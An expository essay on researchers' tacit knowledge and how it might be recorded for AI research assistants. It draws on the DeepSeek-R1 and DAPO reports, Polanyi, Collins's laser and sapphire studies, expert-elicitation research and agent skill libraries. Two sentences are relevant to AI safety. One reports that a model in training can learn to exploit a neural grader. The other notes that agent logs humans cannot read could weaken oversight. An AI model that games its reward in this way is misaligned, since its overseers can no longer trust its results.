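# Making a Researcher's Tacit Knowledge Usable by Future AI Research Assistants

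## What researchers know but do not write down

Tacit knowledge is what a person knows and uses in their work but has not put into words, or cannot. Researchers have a lot of it, such as how to get a method to run, why the team chose one design over another, and which approaches the team tried and gave up. Colleagues have long passed this knowledge on by working side by side, and published papers mostly leave it out. AI models now do some research work, but a model used on a project has little information about it except what somebody recorded. Codification means turning tacit knowledge into text, code, diagrams or data that others can use without its owner. People who work on AI research tools disagree about how much tacit knowledge can be codified.

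### A missing training setting

*DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes how the company trained a model to reason at length before answering. The team used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to a problem, a program scores them, and training makes the better answers more likely. Their algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has a setting, ε, that limits how far one update can shift the probability of a token, which is a word or a piece of one. In the section on the algorithm, the team calls ε a hyper-parameter, meaning a number the experimenter picks, but doesn't give its value. The team explains in half a sentence that it chose GRPO to save training costs, because GRPO does without a second model that is usually as large as the first.

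Two months later, a group from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong reported in *DAPO* (2025) that they had tried GRPO on Qwen2.5-32B, an open model. Their trained model scored 30 points on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. DeepSeek had trained the same model with GRPO, and its version had scored 47. Other groups had had similar trouble, and the ByteDance group suspected that DeepSeek had left out important details.

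In its own runs, the group saw the model's answers to the same question become nearly identical early in training, so that it stopped exploring. They attributed this partly to ε. At the usual value of 0.2, one update can raise a token's probability from 0.01 to at most 0.012. For a token already at 0.9, the limit is 1.08, which has no effect because a probability can't exceed 1. Favoured tokens can therefore keep gaining while rare ones barely move. The group split ε in two, leaving the lower limit at 0.2 and raising the upper one to 0.28. They also wrote down that they had not loosened the lower limit because doing so would push the probability of some tokens to zero.

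That change added two points. Better handling of over-long answers added nine, a different way of averaging over tokens added one, and discarding questions that the model always or never got right added eight, for a final score of 50. The group added these changes one after another, so the gain credited to each depends partly on the order. DeepSeek may have reached 47 in another way, and its run took twice as many training steps. Still, a large industrial lab had followed the published method, scored 17 points lower, and had to find out why by experiment.

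DeepSeek was more open than many. Its report has a section on unsuccessful attempts, and *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which maps how research ideas grow out of earlier ones, counts two failures there from the early stages of the project. The team also explains that it did not use a neural network to grade answers because it had found that the model in training may learn to exploit the grader. A newcomer can learn from this that the approach is risky, but not how soon the exploitation starts or how bad it gets. The supplement to the later Nature version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), adds a section comparing GRPO with PPO, the older algorithm that GRPO replaced, and another on training details.

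The ε change spread quickly once somebody had written it down. In *From RL Papers to Framework Code*, Pan (2026) traced new training methods through the code of seven open-source frameworks and found this one in a framework a day after its publication. By October 2026, all seven offered it as an option that a user sets in one line. Pan also describes a similar, older case, in which small choices in the code explained much of PPO's reported advantage over a rival algorithm. A later guide to PPO lists 37 such details.

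### Polanyi's claim

Some knowledge is harder to write down than a value for ε. Michael Polanyi (1962), a physical chemist who became a philosopher, gave the classic account of why in *Tacit Knowing*. He began from the observation that "there are things that we know but cannot tell". The better-known wording, "we can know more than we can tell", comes from his book *The Tacit Dimension* (see the reference page *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge*).

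Polanyi explained this by distinguishing two kinds of awareness. Someone who recognises a friend relies on many features of the face but attends to the friend. He called the awareness of the features subsidiary and the awareness of the friend focal, and argued that a person cannot be aware of the same thing in both ways at once. A pianist who concentrates on their fingers may be unable to keep playing. The knowledge is tacit because it consists in relying on things the knower is not attending to. People struggle to list those things when asked. Even with a file of 550 facial features, British police of the time could assemble only a likeness that served as one clue among others.

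Having the right list may not help much either. *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (Polanyi, 1966) gives the example of riding a bicycle. A rider tipping over by an angle α, at speed v, should steer towards the side of the fall along a curve whose radius is proportional to v²/α, but nobody learns to ride by memorising this rule. Medical students likewise struggle for weeks before they can make out the true shapes in an X-ray of a lung. A teacher can guide them, but each student has to discover something the teacher cannot put into words, and afterwards the student cannot explain it either.

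Polanyi accepted that motion studies can identify some of the muscle movements in a skill, and that this can be useful in training. His "cannot tell" applies to the person who has the skill, so others can still analyse it. But he denied that the analysis is ever complete, since a learner who has mastered the fragments must still find the knack of combining them.

He also made a stronger claim, that "a wholly explicit knowledge is unthinkable". Somebody has to understand a rule and apply it, and no further rule can replace that. A person who has memorized a driving manual still has to learn to drive. He also held that no rules account for how a scientist finds a good idea to start an inquiry. If he was right, readers always need some knowledge of their own to use a written record. It is an open question how much of that knowledge a model trained on a large body of scientific text already has.

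### Collins's three kinds

The sociologist Harry Collins came to tacit knowledge by watching scientists learn to build a new kind of laser, the TEA laser, in the early 1970s. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers of his later book, he complains that Polanyi tended to mystify the subject and that he himself had spent decades using one name for different things. He separates them by the reason each goes unsaid.

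Relational tacit knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason". It goes unsaid because someone is keeping it secret or does not realise that another person needs it. Much of what the laser builders knew was of this kind, but others still had to get it from someone who already had it. The missing ε is another example, since whoever ran the training had a value for it in the code.

Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body or in practised skill. One example from research is Polanyi's taxonomist, an insect specialist who can classify a new specimen only after years of professional practice and who learns much of the skill by handling specimens rather than from books. Collins thinks this knowledge can be made explicit in principle, but as with the bicycle rule, the explicit version may not be enough for a beginner to do the job.

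Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people pick it up by taking part. In Collins's example, a machine can do much of a master baker's work but cannot judge how far a loaf may differ from the ideal and still be acceptable. Research communities have similar habits, for instance in how they prepare data before an experiment. Authors rarely explain these habits because they expect their readers to share them. Collins sees no way to make such knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee", but adds that a genius may prove him wrong tomorrow.

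Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) later applied the scheme in *What Papers Don't Tell You*. They built a system that reproduces machine-learning papers, and sorted the decisions missing from those papers by what an AI agent needs to recover them. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code runner. A component reused from earlier work without comment counts as relational, because the agent can find it in the code of the cited papers. Fixes that the agent can discover only by running the program count as somatic. Shared conventions, such as standard ways of preparing data, count as collective, and the agent finds them by comparing many projects.

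This is useful for machine learning, but it departs from what Collins meant. Li and colleagues count a decision as tacit only if an agent can work it out once it has all that material, so their definition excludes anything nobody can recover. They treat collective knowledge as a set of conventions that someone could list, whereas Collins meant judgements that shift with the situation, which a list may not capture. He also warns that the three kinds usually occur together and feel alike to the person trying to learn them, which makes it hard to say in advance what a researcher could write down if asked.

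### Why papers leave the process out

The biologist Peter Medawar blamed the form of the scientific paper. *Is the scientific paper a fraud?* (Medawar, 1964), a BBC talk, argues that it is, because it "misrepresents the processes of thought" behind the work, even when the facts it reports are true. In the results section, the author pretends that facts flowed into an empty mind, and in the discussion pretends to wonder whether they mean anything. In reality, scientists start from an expectation and use it to judge which observations are relevant and which methods to use or discard. A reader who never sees that expectation cannot tell why the experiment looks the way it does. Medawar wanted authors to put the discussion first and to admit that hypotheses begin as guesses.

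Medawar passed over the methods section as "OK", which people who try to repeat published work would dispute. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two complaints. Its "storytelling tax" is close to Medawar's point that authors cut failed experiments and rejected ideas to make a branching search look like a straight line. Its "engineering tax" is the gap between the detail that convinces a reviewer and the detail needed to run the method. By the paper's count, a sample of machine-learning papers fully specified fewer than half of the details needed to reproduce the work. A scientist whom Collins interviewed had made the same complaint, saying that a journal article has enough to show that the authors did the work but "never enough to enable anyone else to do it" (quoted in Georgescu and Narayanamurti, *Can AI Make Scientific Breakthroughs?*).

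Incentives also discourage researchers from writing down what they know. Georgescu and Narayanamurti point out that know-how gives a laboratory or a company an edge over its rivals, so its owners have little reason to share it. Liu and colleagues add that earlier attempts to publish the process, such as journals for negative results, failed because researchers weren't rewarded for the extra writing. Knowledge of what failed is then passed on mainly in conversation, over lunch with a technician or a beer at a conference, and some of it is lost when a postdoc leaves.

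### What makes a record legible

A research record is any written account of a project meant for later use, including its methods, reasons and failures. It is legible when a reader outside the project can understand it and act on it. Outsiders can often understand a good paper but not act on it. For example, they can follow the argument for GRPO and still not know what value to use for ε. A complete folder of logs can have the opposite problem, because it contains every number but doesn't show which ones mattered.

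Liu and colleagues propose a demanding test of whether a record can be acted on. A record is sufficient if a capable coding agent can reproduce the central result from it with no human help and no outside material. They intend the test to measure what the record contains rather than what current agents can do. Passing it does not guarantee that people can follow the record. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) warns that human experts may be unable to read the long logs that agents produce, and that relying on records made for machines could interfere with human oversight. A record that only a model can use is therefore legible only in a limited sense.

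### How a record reaches a model

AI research assistants now do much more than answer questions. *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system for social science with 26 skills, each a set of written instructions that an agent loads for one kind of task. The system searches the literature, proposes hypotheses, writes and runs the statistical code, drafts the paper and simulates the reviewers. Zhang judged in March 2026 that such agents were fast and thorough but weak on original theory and on the tacit knowledge of a field. Zhang argued this from one system and did not test it, and models have improved a good deal since.

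Information about an earlier project reaches an assistant of this kind in one of three ways. The most direct is to put the record in the model's context, the text available to it while it works. A researcher can paste in a page of notes, or an agent can open a file in the project folder. The model can then use the exact words, including a setting such as 0.28, and the researcher can correct them the same afternoon. But context is limited, and a long record leaves less room for other material. Liu and colleagues therefore put an index of about 500 tokens at the front, so that an agent can decide whether the project is relevant and open only the files it needs.

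An agent can also search for the record without anyone handing it over. Zhang's system searches the researcher's own reference library and then the web. For this to work, the record has to be stored where the agent can reach it and contain words the agent would search for. Much of what Georgescu and Narayanamurti call grey literature, such as lab notebooks, manuals and technical notes, is not stored where an agent can reach it.

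The record can also form part of the training data, so that the model has absorbed it before anyone asks a question. This reaches every user of the model at once, but it is slow because a note written today can only influence models trained later. The note's author also cannot choose what the model retains. Training data may include only part of the literature. Georgescu and Narayanamurti estimate that about 35% of the publications in one large index are open to all, and a little under half once they add publishers with public deals with AI companies. They leave out unlicensed copies, so models may have seen more than that. Even when a model has seen a document, it may not recall it accurately. Zhang's system treats a model's memory of citations as unreliable and checks each one against a library or database.

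All three routes depend on an existing record, but there is no agreement on who should make it or whether anyone needs to. Some believe experts can write down most of what they know, though this takes time that someone has to provide. Another view, closer to Polanyi and Collins, is that people can learn some research skills only through practice and contact with those who already have them. Liu and colleagues would rather record the work as it happens, from researchers' conversations with their agents, than ask anyone to reconstruct it afterwards. Others expect capable models to need little written help because they will work out what the papers left unsaid.

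## The view that research expertise can be written down at a cost

DeepSeek's value for ε was a number in a file, and anyone on the team could have copied it into the report in a few seconds. Some people think most tacit knowledge is like this. They accept that experts leave a great deal unsaid, but think this is because writing it down takes effort and brings little reward, not because it can't be put into words. Collins's relational knowledge fits that description by definition, but the claim that much seemingly deeper knowledge also fits it is more contested.

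### Codification as a choice

Economists made the best-known case for this view. Cowan, David and Foray (2000), in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*, thought their colleagues had come to use "tacit" for anything that nobody had written down, and asked why people leave particular things unwritten. Kimble, in *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge*, quotes their answer to whether a group will codify what it knows: "the choices will depend on the perceived costs and benefits".

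Cowan and colleagues start from the codebook, which is whatever a group treats as the authority on what its terms and procedures mean, such as a standard textbook or a laboratory manual. If a group has a codebook and refers to it, its knowledge is already codified. They set aside knowledge that nobody could articulate, calling it "not very interesting". They think observers often misjudge the remaining kind, which people could articulate but apparently haven't. Members of a research group may know their codebook so well that they no longer open it or mention it. A visitor who sees them working without instructions concludes that their knowledge is tacit, although it is all in print. For example, a machine-learning team that always raises the learning rate gradually at the start of training may never explain the habit to a new member, but the explanation is in papers that the older members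 read years ago. Cowan and colleagues believe that many of the studies showing how much depends on tacit knowledge made this mistake.

Other groups really have no codebook. If their members agree on what to do, they don't need written rules, so nobody writes them. If they disagree, they want rules, and a recognised authority can supply them. Without such an authority, people tend to defer to a guru. On this account, an unwritten convention may be quite easy to state, and nobody has written it down because it has never caused an argument. The ByteDance group's failure to match DeepSeek's score was a dispute of a kind, and it led to a written account of ε within two months.

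Kimble uses the same scheme to work out what codification costs. Starting a codebook is expensive because somebody has to develop the concepts and vocabulary before recording anything, and it costs more when experts disagree. Adding to an existing codebook is much cheaper, but new entries introduce new terms and draw on old ones, so somebody has to keep the whole codebook consistent. This is hardest in a new field whose language has not settled. The economists Cohendet and Steinmueller, whom Kimble cites, expected codebooks to become increasingly worthwhile for stable matters, such as statements about a physical process, and less so for skills that depend on shifting relations between people.

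An organisation may want to keep its know-how from rivals. O'Hara and Shadbolt point out in *Managing Knowledge Capture* that employees whose expertise gives them bargaining power may also not cooperate fully with an attempt to record it. Each organisation also has a reason to wait, because knowledge that someone else has written down often costs almost nothing to acquire. If they all wait for another organisation to pay for the writing, nobody does it.

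### What changes when the reader is a machine

The economists worked out these costs for human readers, who are slow and expensive. A capable model probably reduces them, because it has learned the vocabulary of most fields in training and the author rarely has to build a codebook first. A layperson couldn't follow a line such as "upper clip 0.28; lower kept at 0.2, since loosening it drives some tokens to zero", but it may be enough for a model trained on the GRPO literature. The author can also skip much of the editing, because a model can work from rough notes and search a hundred pages for the relevant one. It can also interview the author and draft the note.

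The benefits of writing expertise down also grow, because agents could consult the same file on every run, whereas a laboratory manual might have a few dozen readers in its lifetime. Spending ten minutes recording why a setting matters may be worthwhile if it prevents several failed training runs, even if it hardly was when the only likely reader was next year's student.

The expert still has to remember what they did and check the draft, and the expert's time was often the scarcest resource already. Upkeep may matter more than before, because an agent may just follow an outdated instruction that a person could ask a colleague about. Secrecy becomes harder, since a rival's model can also use a record that works for any model.

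One objection would remain even if writing expertise down cost less. Kimble takes it from Duguid, who noted that if a message needs a codebook, the codebook needs another codebook, and so on without end. People escape this regress by drawing on what they already know. A model can probably do the same where its training covered similar work, but less reliably where a laboratory's practice is unlike anything published.

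### Nonaka's cycle and its critics

Ikujiro Nonaka and Hirotaka Takeuchi, who studied Japanese companies, gave managers a more optimistic theory in the 1990s. They held that organisations create knowledge by converting it back and forth between tacit and explicit forms, in a cycle of four steps. It begins with socialisation, in which an apprentice picks up tacit knowledge by working alongside an expert. In externalisation, the apprentice puts this knowledge into words. In combination, the organisation joins the new text to its other explicit knowledge. In internalisation, people use the result until it becomes tacit again.

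In a research group, the cycle could begin when a student learns from a postdoc to recognise a training run that is about to fail. The student then writes a page describing the warning signs, and the group merges it into its guide to monitoring experiments. New members follow the guide, and after a year they notice the signs without thinking about the guide. The cycle can then start again from what those members have learned. Nonaka expected it to widen from individuals to groups and then to whole organisations.

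Nonaka credited Polanyi with dividing knowledge into tacit and explicit kinds, but critics dispute this reading. In Kimble's account, Polanyi meant that all knowing has a tacit part, so tacit knowledge cannot be converted into a separate, explicit kind. Polanyi gave the example of a traveller who describes a journey in a letter to a friend. Each relies on their own experience, the traveller to make sense of the journey and the friend to make sense of the letter, so the letter is useful but does not contain the traveller's knowledge.

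The best-known version of this objection comes from the organisation theorist Haridimos Tsoukas, who argued that Nonaka and Takeuchi had mistaken tacit knowledge for explicit knowledge that has not yet been put into words. Stephen Gourlay added that the cases Nonaka and Takeuchi offered as evidence of conversion had simpler explanations. Nonaka later described tacit and explicit knowledge as the ends of a continuum, but Kimble thinks this is still very different from Polanyi's view.

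The critics are probably right about Polanyi, but this weakens the practical case less than it may seem to. O'Hara and Shadbolt, who want organisations to capture knowledge, already concede that the expert's tacit knowledge stays with the expert, that readers need tacit knowledge of their own to understand the text, and that the text may leave out much that matters. They treat the text as a partial substitute for the expert. How good a substitute it is depends on how much experts can say about their own work, which researchers have measured.

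### Drawing knowledge out of experts

AI researchers faced this problem in the 1970s and 1980s, when programmers built expert systems, which imitated a specialist by applying hundreds of hand-written if-then rules. A knowledge engineer interviewed the specialist, turned the answers into rules, ran the program on test cases and took its errors back to the specialist. Obtaining the rules was much harder than running them, a problem Edward Feigenbaum, one of the field's founders, named the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. According to O'Hara and Shadbolt, such an effort requires an engineer, software, many hours of the experts' time and a suitable notation.

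Specialists often gave textbook answers when asked for their rules. Elicitation, the work of drawing knowledge out of an expert, therefore shifted towards questions about particular past cases. The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues developed one such technique, the critical decision method, in the 1980s while studying how fire commanders make decisions.

The interviewer first asks for a real incident, preferably a difficult one in which experience made a difference. The expert tells the whole story without interruption, and the interviewer tells it back so that the expert can correct it. Together they put the events on a timeline and mark each point where the expert could have acted differently. The interviewer then goes through the story again and asks what the expert noticed at each of these points, what they expected to happen next, which other options they considered, and whether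 the situation reminded them of an earlier one. Finally, the interviewer changes a detail and asks what the expert would have done, or asks what a beginner would have missed.

An interviewer could use the method on the GRPO run that scored 30 points. The team might say they looked at how varied the model's answers were. The interviewer would then ask what made them look there first, how early the answers began to converge, and what pattern would have made them suspect the grading program instead. Each reply takes only a sentence or two, but most have no natural place in a paper.

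Some of the best measurements of what experts leave out come from studies of surgeons. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) describes how researchers filmed three experts teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens an airway through the front of the neck. They then interviewed each expert using cognitive task analysis, a family of structured methods that includes Klein's. Interviews with three more surgeons helped them produce a reference list of 46 steps, and they compared what each expert had said with that list.

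| Part of the reference list | Steps | Share that experts left out while teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 14 | 71% |
| Actions | 27 | 51% |
| Decisions | 5 | 73% |

The experts were teaching, so they were trying to be complete. They mentioned about half of the actions but explained how to perform only 13% of them. In the interviews, they described 44% of all steps when they spoke freely and 66% once the interviewer prompted them.

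The study was small, with three experts and five decision steps, and the exact percentages would shift with a few more surgeons. Both sides can cite the result. Prompting recovered a good part of what the surgeons had left out, which suggests that they could put much of it into words. But after a trained interviewer had questioned them, they still missed a third of the list on average. The list itself came from what surgeons could say in interviews, so any part of the operation that can't be put into words would be absent from it and would not have been counted as missing.

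Researchers describing their own work do little better. Feldon (2007), in *Experimental design and analysis strategies*, studied how people at different levels of expertise design experiments and evaluate the results. Some began with a strong prediction from a theory, others with a complex exploratory design that they hoped would reveal a pattern, and others with the simplest designs possible, adding up the results as they went. They could state their overall strategy clearly, but their descriptions left out at least 48% of the steps they took.

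Researchers may also describe their own reasoning inaccurately. In *Do psychology researchers tell it like it is* (Feldon, 2010), researchers designed a simulated experiment and analysed its data while explaining how they were solving the problem. Their explanations were largely inaccurate, and inaccurate statements were more frequent where they did more abstract thinking, such as building a mental model of the situation. A reader may notice a gap in a record and ask about it, but a confident, mistaken account of a decision gives no such warning, and a model has no obvious way to tell it from a correct one. Accounts of reasoning therefore need checking against what the researcher did, which adds to the work of recording expertise.

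### What companies learned from document stores

In the 1990s, many companies tried to codify knowledge on a large scale by building databases of reports, slides and best practices for their staff. In *Toward a Theory of Knowledge Reuse*, Markus (2001) reviewed the evidence on who uses such databases and found four kinds of reader with different requirements. Shared work producers return to records they made themselves. Shared work practitioners do similar work elsewhere and use each other's contributions. Expertise-seeking novices want to do something that others already know how to do. Secondary knowledge miners search records for answers to questions the writers never had in mind.

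The same differences would arise in research. A team reopening its own code after a year mostly needs to be reminded why it made certain choices. Another laboratory working on the same problem wants to know how far to trust a result and under what conditions the result held. A newcomer has to learn the terms and steps that everyone else takes for granted. Somebody looking for patterns across 500 old training runs needs to know how each run was produced. An AI assistant may be any of these readers. It often knows the field like a specialist but is new to the project, so notes written for students may explain the wrong things.

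Markus reports that the stores often failed to give readers what they needed. A record usually needs considerable rework before a new kind of reader can use it, and its writers rarely have the time or incentive to do this. Markus recommends using incentives carefully and having human or technical intermediaries adapt the material. A language model could do much of this adapting, turning one set of notes into a summary for a colleague and a tutorial for a student. But it can't recover reasons that nobody recorded, and it may well invent them.

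More documents did not reliably help either. O'Hara and Shadbolt describe a study of multinational companies in which Schulz and Jobe found no sign that units with high levels of codification did better or worse than the rest. But units benefited when they chose a form that suited the content, such as numbers for technical knowledge and text for marketing.

At one consulting firm, using the documents was associated with worse results. In *When Using Knowledge Can Hurt Performance*, Haas and Hansen (2005) studied 182 bids for new contracts at a firm with more than 10,000 consultants. Each sales team's leader reported how heavily the team had used the firm's document database, how many hours of advice it received from colleagues outside the team, how experienced it was in that kind of work, and how many rivals were bidding. Most of the analysis covers the 102 bids that had competitors, of which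 the firm won 45.

Teams that used more documents were less likely to win, and the harm was greater for more experienced teams. In Haas and Hansen's statistical model, one standard deviation of extra document use changed the log-odds of winning by −3.71 − 1.35*E*, where *E* is the team's experience in standard deviations above or below average. Even for a very inexperienced team (*E* = −2) with a typical number of rivals, the change is about −1.0, which cuts the odds of winning by almost two thirds. In the combinations of experience and competition they plotted, documents helped only inexperienced teams with few rivals. Advice from colleagues helped inexperienced teams and teams with many rivals.

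Haas and Hansen attribute this partly to tight bid deadlines, because finding and reworking old documents took time away from the client's problem. An experienced team already knew most of what it found. They also note that rival firms had similar documents, so a team that relied on them risked offering what everyone else offered. Advice was easier to fit to the client. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Does Knowledge Sharing Deliver on Its Promises*, Haas says that documents suit knowledge that "can be readily codified", such as certain procedures and data, while direct contact can convey what is hard to put in writing.

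For a team of average experience, the formula implies that one standard deviation of extra document use cuts the odds of winning by about 98%, which is hard to believe. The model fits more than a dozen variables to 102 bids, and estimates from so few cases are often exaggerated. Teams also were not randomly assigned to use documents, so they may have turned to them because a bid was already going badly. Haas and Hansen controlled for several such explanations, including the team leader's sales experience and the firm's existing ties to the client. They also checked whether leaders who knew they had lost were blaming the documents, and found no sign of it.

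Reading time should matter less for a model, which reads quickly. Sameness could be a bigger problem in research than in consulting, because a research project earns credit for being different, and thousands of agents might read the same few records.

### How much of the gap in papers is cheap to close

Liu and colleagues, who counted underspecified details in machine-learning papers, also identified what kinds of detail were missing. They used PaperBench, a test in which AI agents try to reproduce 23 papers from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning. Experts had listed 8,921 requirements for reproducing these papers, and Liu and colleagues found that the text of the papers fully specified 45.4% of them. The share was lowest for requirements about writing code, at 37.3%. Missing hyperparameters made up 26.2% of the gaps.

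The hyperparameters are the easiest to supply, because they must already be in some file or command for the experiment to run, and a short script can copy them into an appendix. If each incompletely specified item counts as one gap, missing hyperparameters account for about 1,280 of the roughly 4,870 gaps. Supplying them all would raise the share of fully specified items from 45.4% to roughly 60%. That is a large gain for very little work, but two in five items would still be incomplete.

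Some of the remaining gaps may already be filled outside the papers. Liu and colleagues compared the items only with the papers, but many authors also publish their code. A detail that is in the code but not in the paper is already codified in Cowan and colleagues' sense, and the remaining work is to find it and connect it to the right sentence. An agent can do much of that work. If no code is public, the authors would have to describe the implementation themselves, which takes longer but rarely requires them to discover anything new.

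The count is biased towards the view that expertise can be written down, because experts had to put every item into words before anyone could check it. It provides little evidence about knowledge that the experts could not express. It also covers only what someone has to do to reproduce the work, which leaves out most of what someone extending it would want to know, such as why the authors chose one design and what they tried before it.

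The effort needed to write down research expertise varies. The reason for a setting such as ε fits in a sentence, but finding it out took a series of training runs. An author who has done those runs can easily pass on the lesson, but one who used a good value by luck, or copied it from an earlier project, has no lesson to write down, so interviewing them won't produce one.

### Expert rules for AI agents

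Companies have begun to codify their experts' knowledge again, this time for AI agents. *Knowledge Activation* (Bakal, 2026) describes how Yahoo did this for its software engineers. According to Bakal, models learn the habits of public software projects in training, but not the rules of a particular company. An agent guesses, breaks a local convention, is corrected, and then breaks another. Each failed attempt also takes up room in the agent's context. Senior engineers keep having to supply the same information, an overhead that Bakal calls the institutional knowledge tax.

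Yahoo's answer was a set of 87 skills. In Bakal's design, a skill sets out a task's purpose, procedure, tools and limits, and names the skills an agent may need next. It can also include a validator, a script that checks the result against the company's standards without waiting for a person. In an anonymous survey, 67 engineers reported saving an average of 2.6 hours a week. People tend to be poor judges of time saved, but the engineers' estimate gives some idea of the benefit to weigh against the work of writing and maintaining 87 skills. Bakal's argument also suggests leaving out what the model already learned from public code.

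In a Siemens project described in *How to Build AI Agents by Augmenting LLMs*, Ulan uulu, Kulyabin and colleagues (2026) wanted to build an agent that could draw useful charts from engineering simulations for people without specialist training. They interviewed an expert in the simulation software and an expert in data visualisation for 60 to 90 minutes each. The simulation expert's first rule was to check, before drawing any conclusion, whether the results had converged, meaning that further computation no longer changed them much. The team turned rules like this into Python functions. The visualisation expert gave guidelines, such as using dashed lines for values that had not converged and showing at most two variables on one kind of plot. The team judged these guidelines too dependent on context to become simple rules, so they gave them to the model as text.

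Over five engineering scenarios, evaluators gave the agent's output an average of 2.60 on a scale from 0 to 3, against 0.85 for a system that used a language model and retrieved reference material but had none of the experts' rules. In early tests, the coded rules alone produced charts that lacked insight, and the model alone produced charts that did not suit the field.

That is a very good result from two interviews, though the agent also had a component for sorting requests, so the rules may not account for all of it. The task was also favourable because, by the team's account, the experts "articulated clear, actionable rules" that needed no interpretation. The team call this tacit knowledge, but it sounds much like what Cowan and colleagues described, knowledge that people can state once somebody asks. The team also defend using only two experts by arguing that one to three are enough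 to build a coherent knowledge base. The surgeons' interviews give some reason to doubt this, since a set of rules can be coherent and still lack a third of the steps. Such gaps are easier to find when drawing charts, because an expert can look at a bad chart and say which rule is missing, while a researcher who chooses the wrong experiment may wait months for the same correction.

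## The view that some research skill passes only through practice and contact

The Siemens experts could state their rules once somebody asked. Sociologists who followed experimental scientists found cases where asking did not work, because the people who could do the experiment didn't know what to mention and their visitors didn't know what to ask. The sociologists think learning to do an experiment is more like learning a language than collecting facts, and that people learn by working with someone who can already do it or through their own trial and error.

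### Seven laboratories and one laser

Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, followed attempts to build a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced it in early 1970. The device was small and fairly cheap, and anyone who had already built the simple version could build another in a few days. Collins could tell whether a laboratory had acquired the knowledge by whether its laser worked. In the summer of 1971 he found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and interviewed their members. Later he interviewed scientists at the North American laboratories that the British ones had learned from.

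Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with it. One visit was often not enough, so groups went home, failed, and called again. Every laboratory that passed on the skill had built a working laser of its own. He twice heard of people who had tried and failed to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built one.

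One laser design needed electrodes with a special curve. The laboratory that developed it supplied equations for the curve and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. One British group found the machining impossible. Another filed the shapes roughly from templates, an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both of these lasers worked. Collins thinks that conversation between the groups could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

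In an interview for Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins describes a similar trap. Someone building a laser from a circuit diagram would naturally leave the heavy capacitor on the bench. The wire from it to the top electrode would then be too long, and the wire's inductance, which resists rapid changes in current, would stop the laser from working. Anyone who had visited a working laboratory would have seen the metal frame that held the capacitor up near the electrode.

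Both lessons can be stated in a sentence, which is the main objection to the laser study. Competing laboratories also withheld some information deliberately. They answered visitors' questions but volunteered little, and one scientist admitted to Collins that he told the truth, "but not the whole truth". Collins later classified this kind of knowledge as relational. By 1974 a journal had printed a far more detailed article, with scale drawings, machining instructions and part numbers. An American laboratory set out to build a laser from it, but first telephoned the authors to check the tolerances, and changed the electrode material after the call. When Collins wrote, he did not yet know whether that laser worked.

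The reply does not explain why nobody had written those sentences earlier. The owners of a working laser often did not know what made it work. One of its developers told Collins he had four contradictory theories about it. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory once saw, only because of his experience, that another group's laser depended on the inductance of its transformer, which people then thought unimportant. An interviewer might well have missed such a detail, since experts can report only what they have noticed. But a visitor can copy a metal frame even if neither the visitor nor the host knows what it is for.

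### Measuring the quality of sapphire

Collins found the same thing decades later in a field with much less secrecy between the two groups. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes how physicists in Glasgow learned to repeat a Russian measurement of the quality factor, or Q, of sapphire. A material's Q measures how slowly its vibrations die away, so a bell that rings for a long time has a high Q. Physicists wanted high-Q mirrors for gravitational-wave detectors. For about 20 years, a team at Moscow State University had reported values of up to 4 × 10⁸ for sapphire at room temperature, but until the summer of 1999 nobody elsewhere had got above about 5 × 10⁷.

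The experimenter hangs a small sapphire cylinder in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, sets it ringing and times the decay. Friction anywhere in the apparatus lowers the measured Q. In 1998 the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian whom Collins calls Checkhov spent a week in Glasgow, but neither visit produced a high Q. Checkhov returned the next summer, and after another week of long days they measured a Q above 10⁸. A member of the Glasgow group later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

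| Detail | What the Russians' publications offered | What the Glasgow group learned from Checkhov |
|---|---|---|
| Grease | A remark that a fatty film, such as pork fat, matters where thread meets crystal | Roughly how much to use, and two ways to apply it |
| Thread length | A drawing with a very short thread, which a reader could take as schematic | The thread really should be that short |
| Clamp | A description of how it works and why it matters | It may need many tiny adjustments |
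| Vacuum | Probably nothing, since reports rarely cover trial runs | A poorer vacuum is good enough for trial runs and halves the pumping time |

The thread length and the vacuum could each be described in a sentence, but the right amount of grease is harder to describe. With too little, the thread sticks and slips, and with too much, the crystal wobbles. A Glasgow physicist judged the amount by looking at the band of grease the thread had left, but could not say exactly what he was looking for. Checkhov sometimes ran the thread across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear to grease it. The group copied him and found that this worked only for people with the right skin, so their notebook recorded whose grease was on each thread. Photographs of good and bad bands might have helped, though Collins thinks some things have to be pointed out or felt.

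The group thought they had mainly learned patience. They used to accept a value after a morning of similar readings, whereas Checkhov would go on for days, changing one thing slightly each time. His visits also gave them a reason to persist. He had left them a crystal that he said had a high Q, but after three weeks and 20 suspensions they could get no more than about 2 × 10⁷. He then checked the Moscow notebooks and told them the crystal was not as good as he had said. They carried on because they had seen how carefully he worked. Someone who knew him only from his papers might have taken his correction for an excuse.

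Collins suggests that authors could convey some of this in writing by reporting how hard a result was to get, for example that the first success took 17 months and about 165 runs, and that a new sample now takes about seven runs. Authors leave such figures out because difficulty looks like weakness, but readers could use them to judge how long to keep trying before they doubt the result or themselves.

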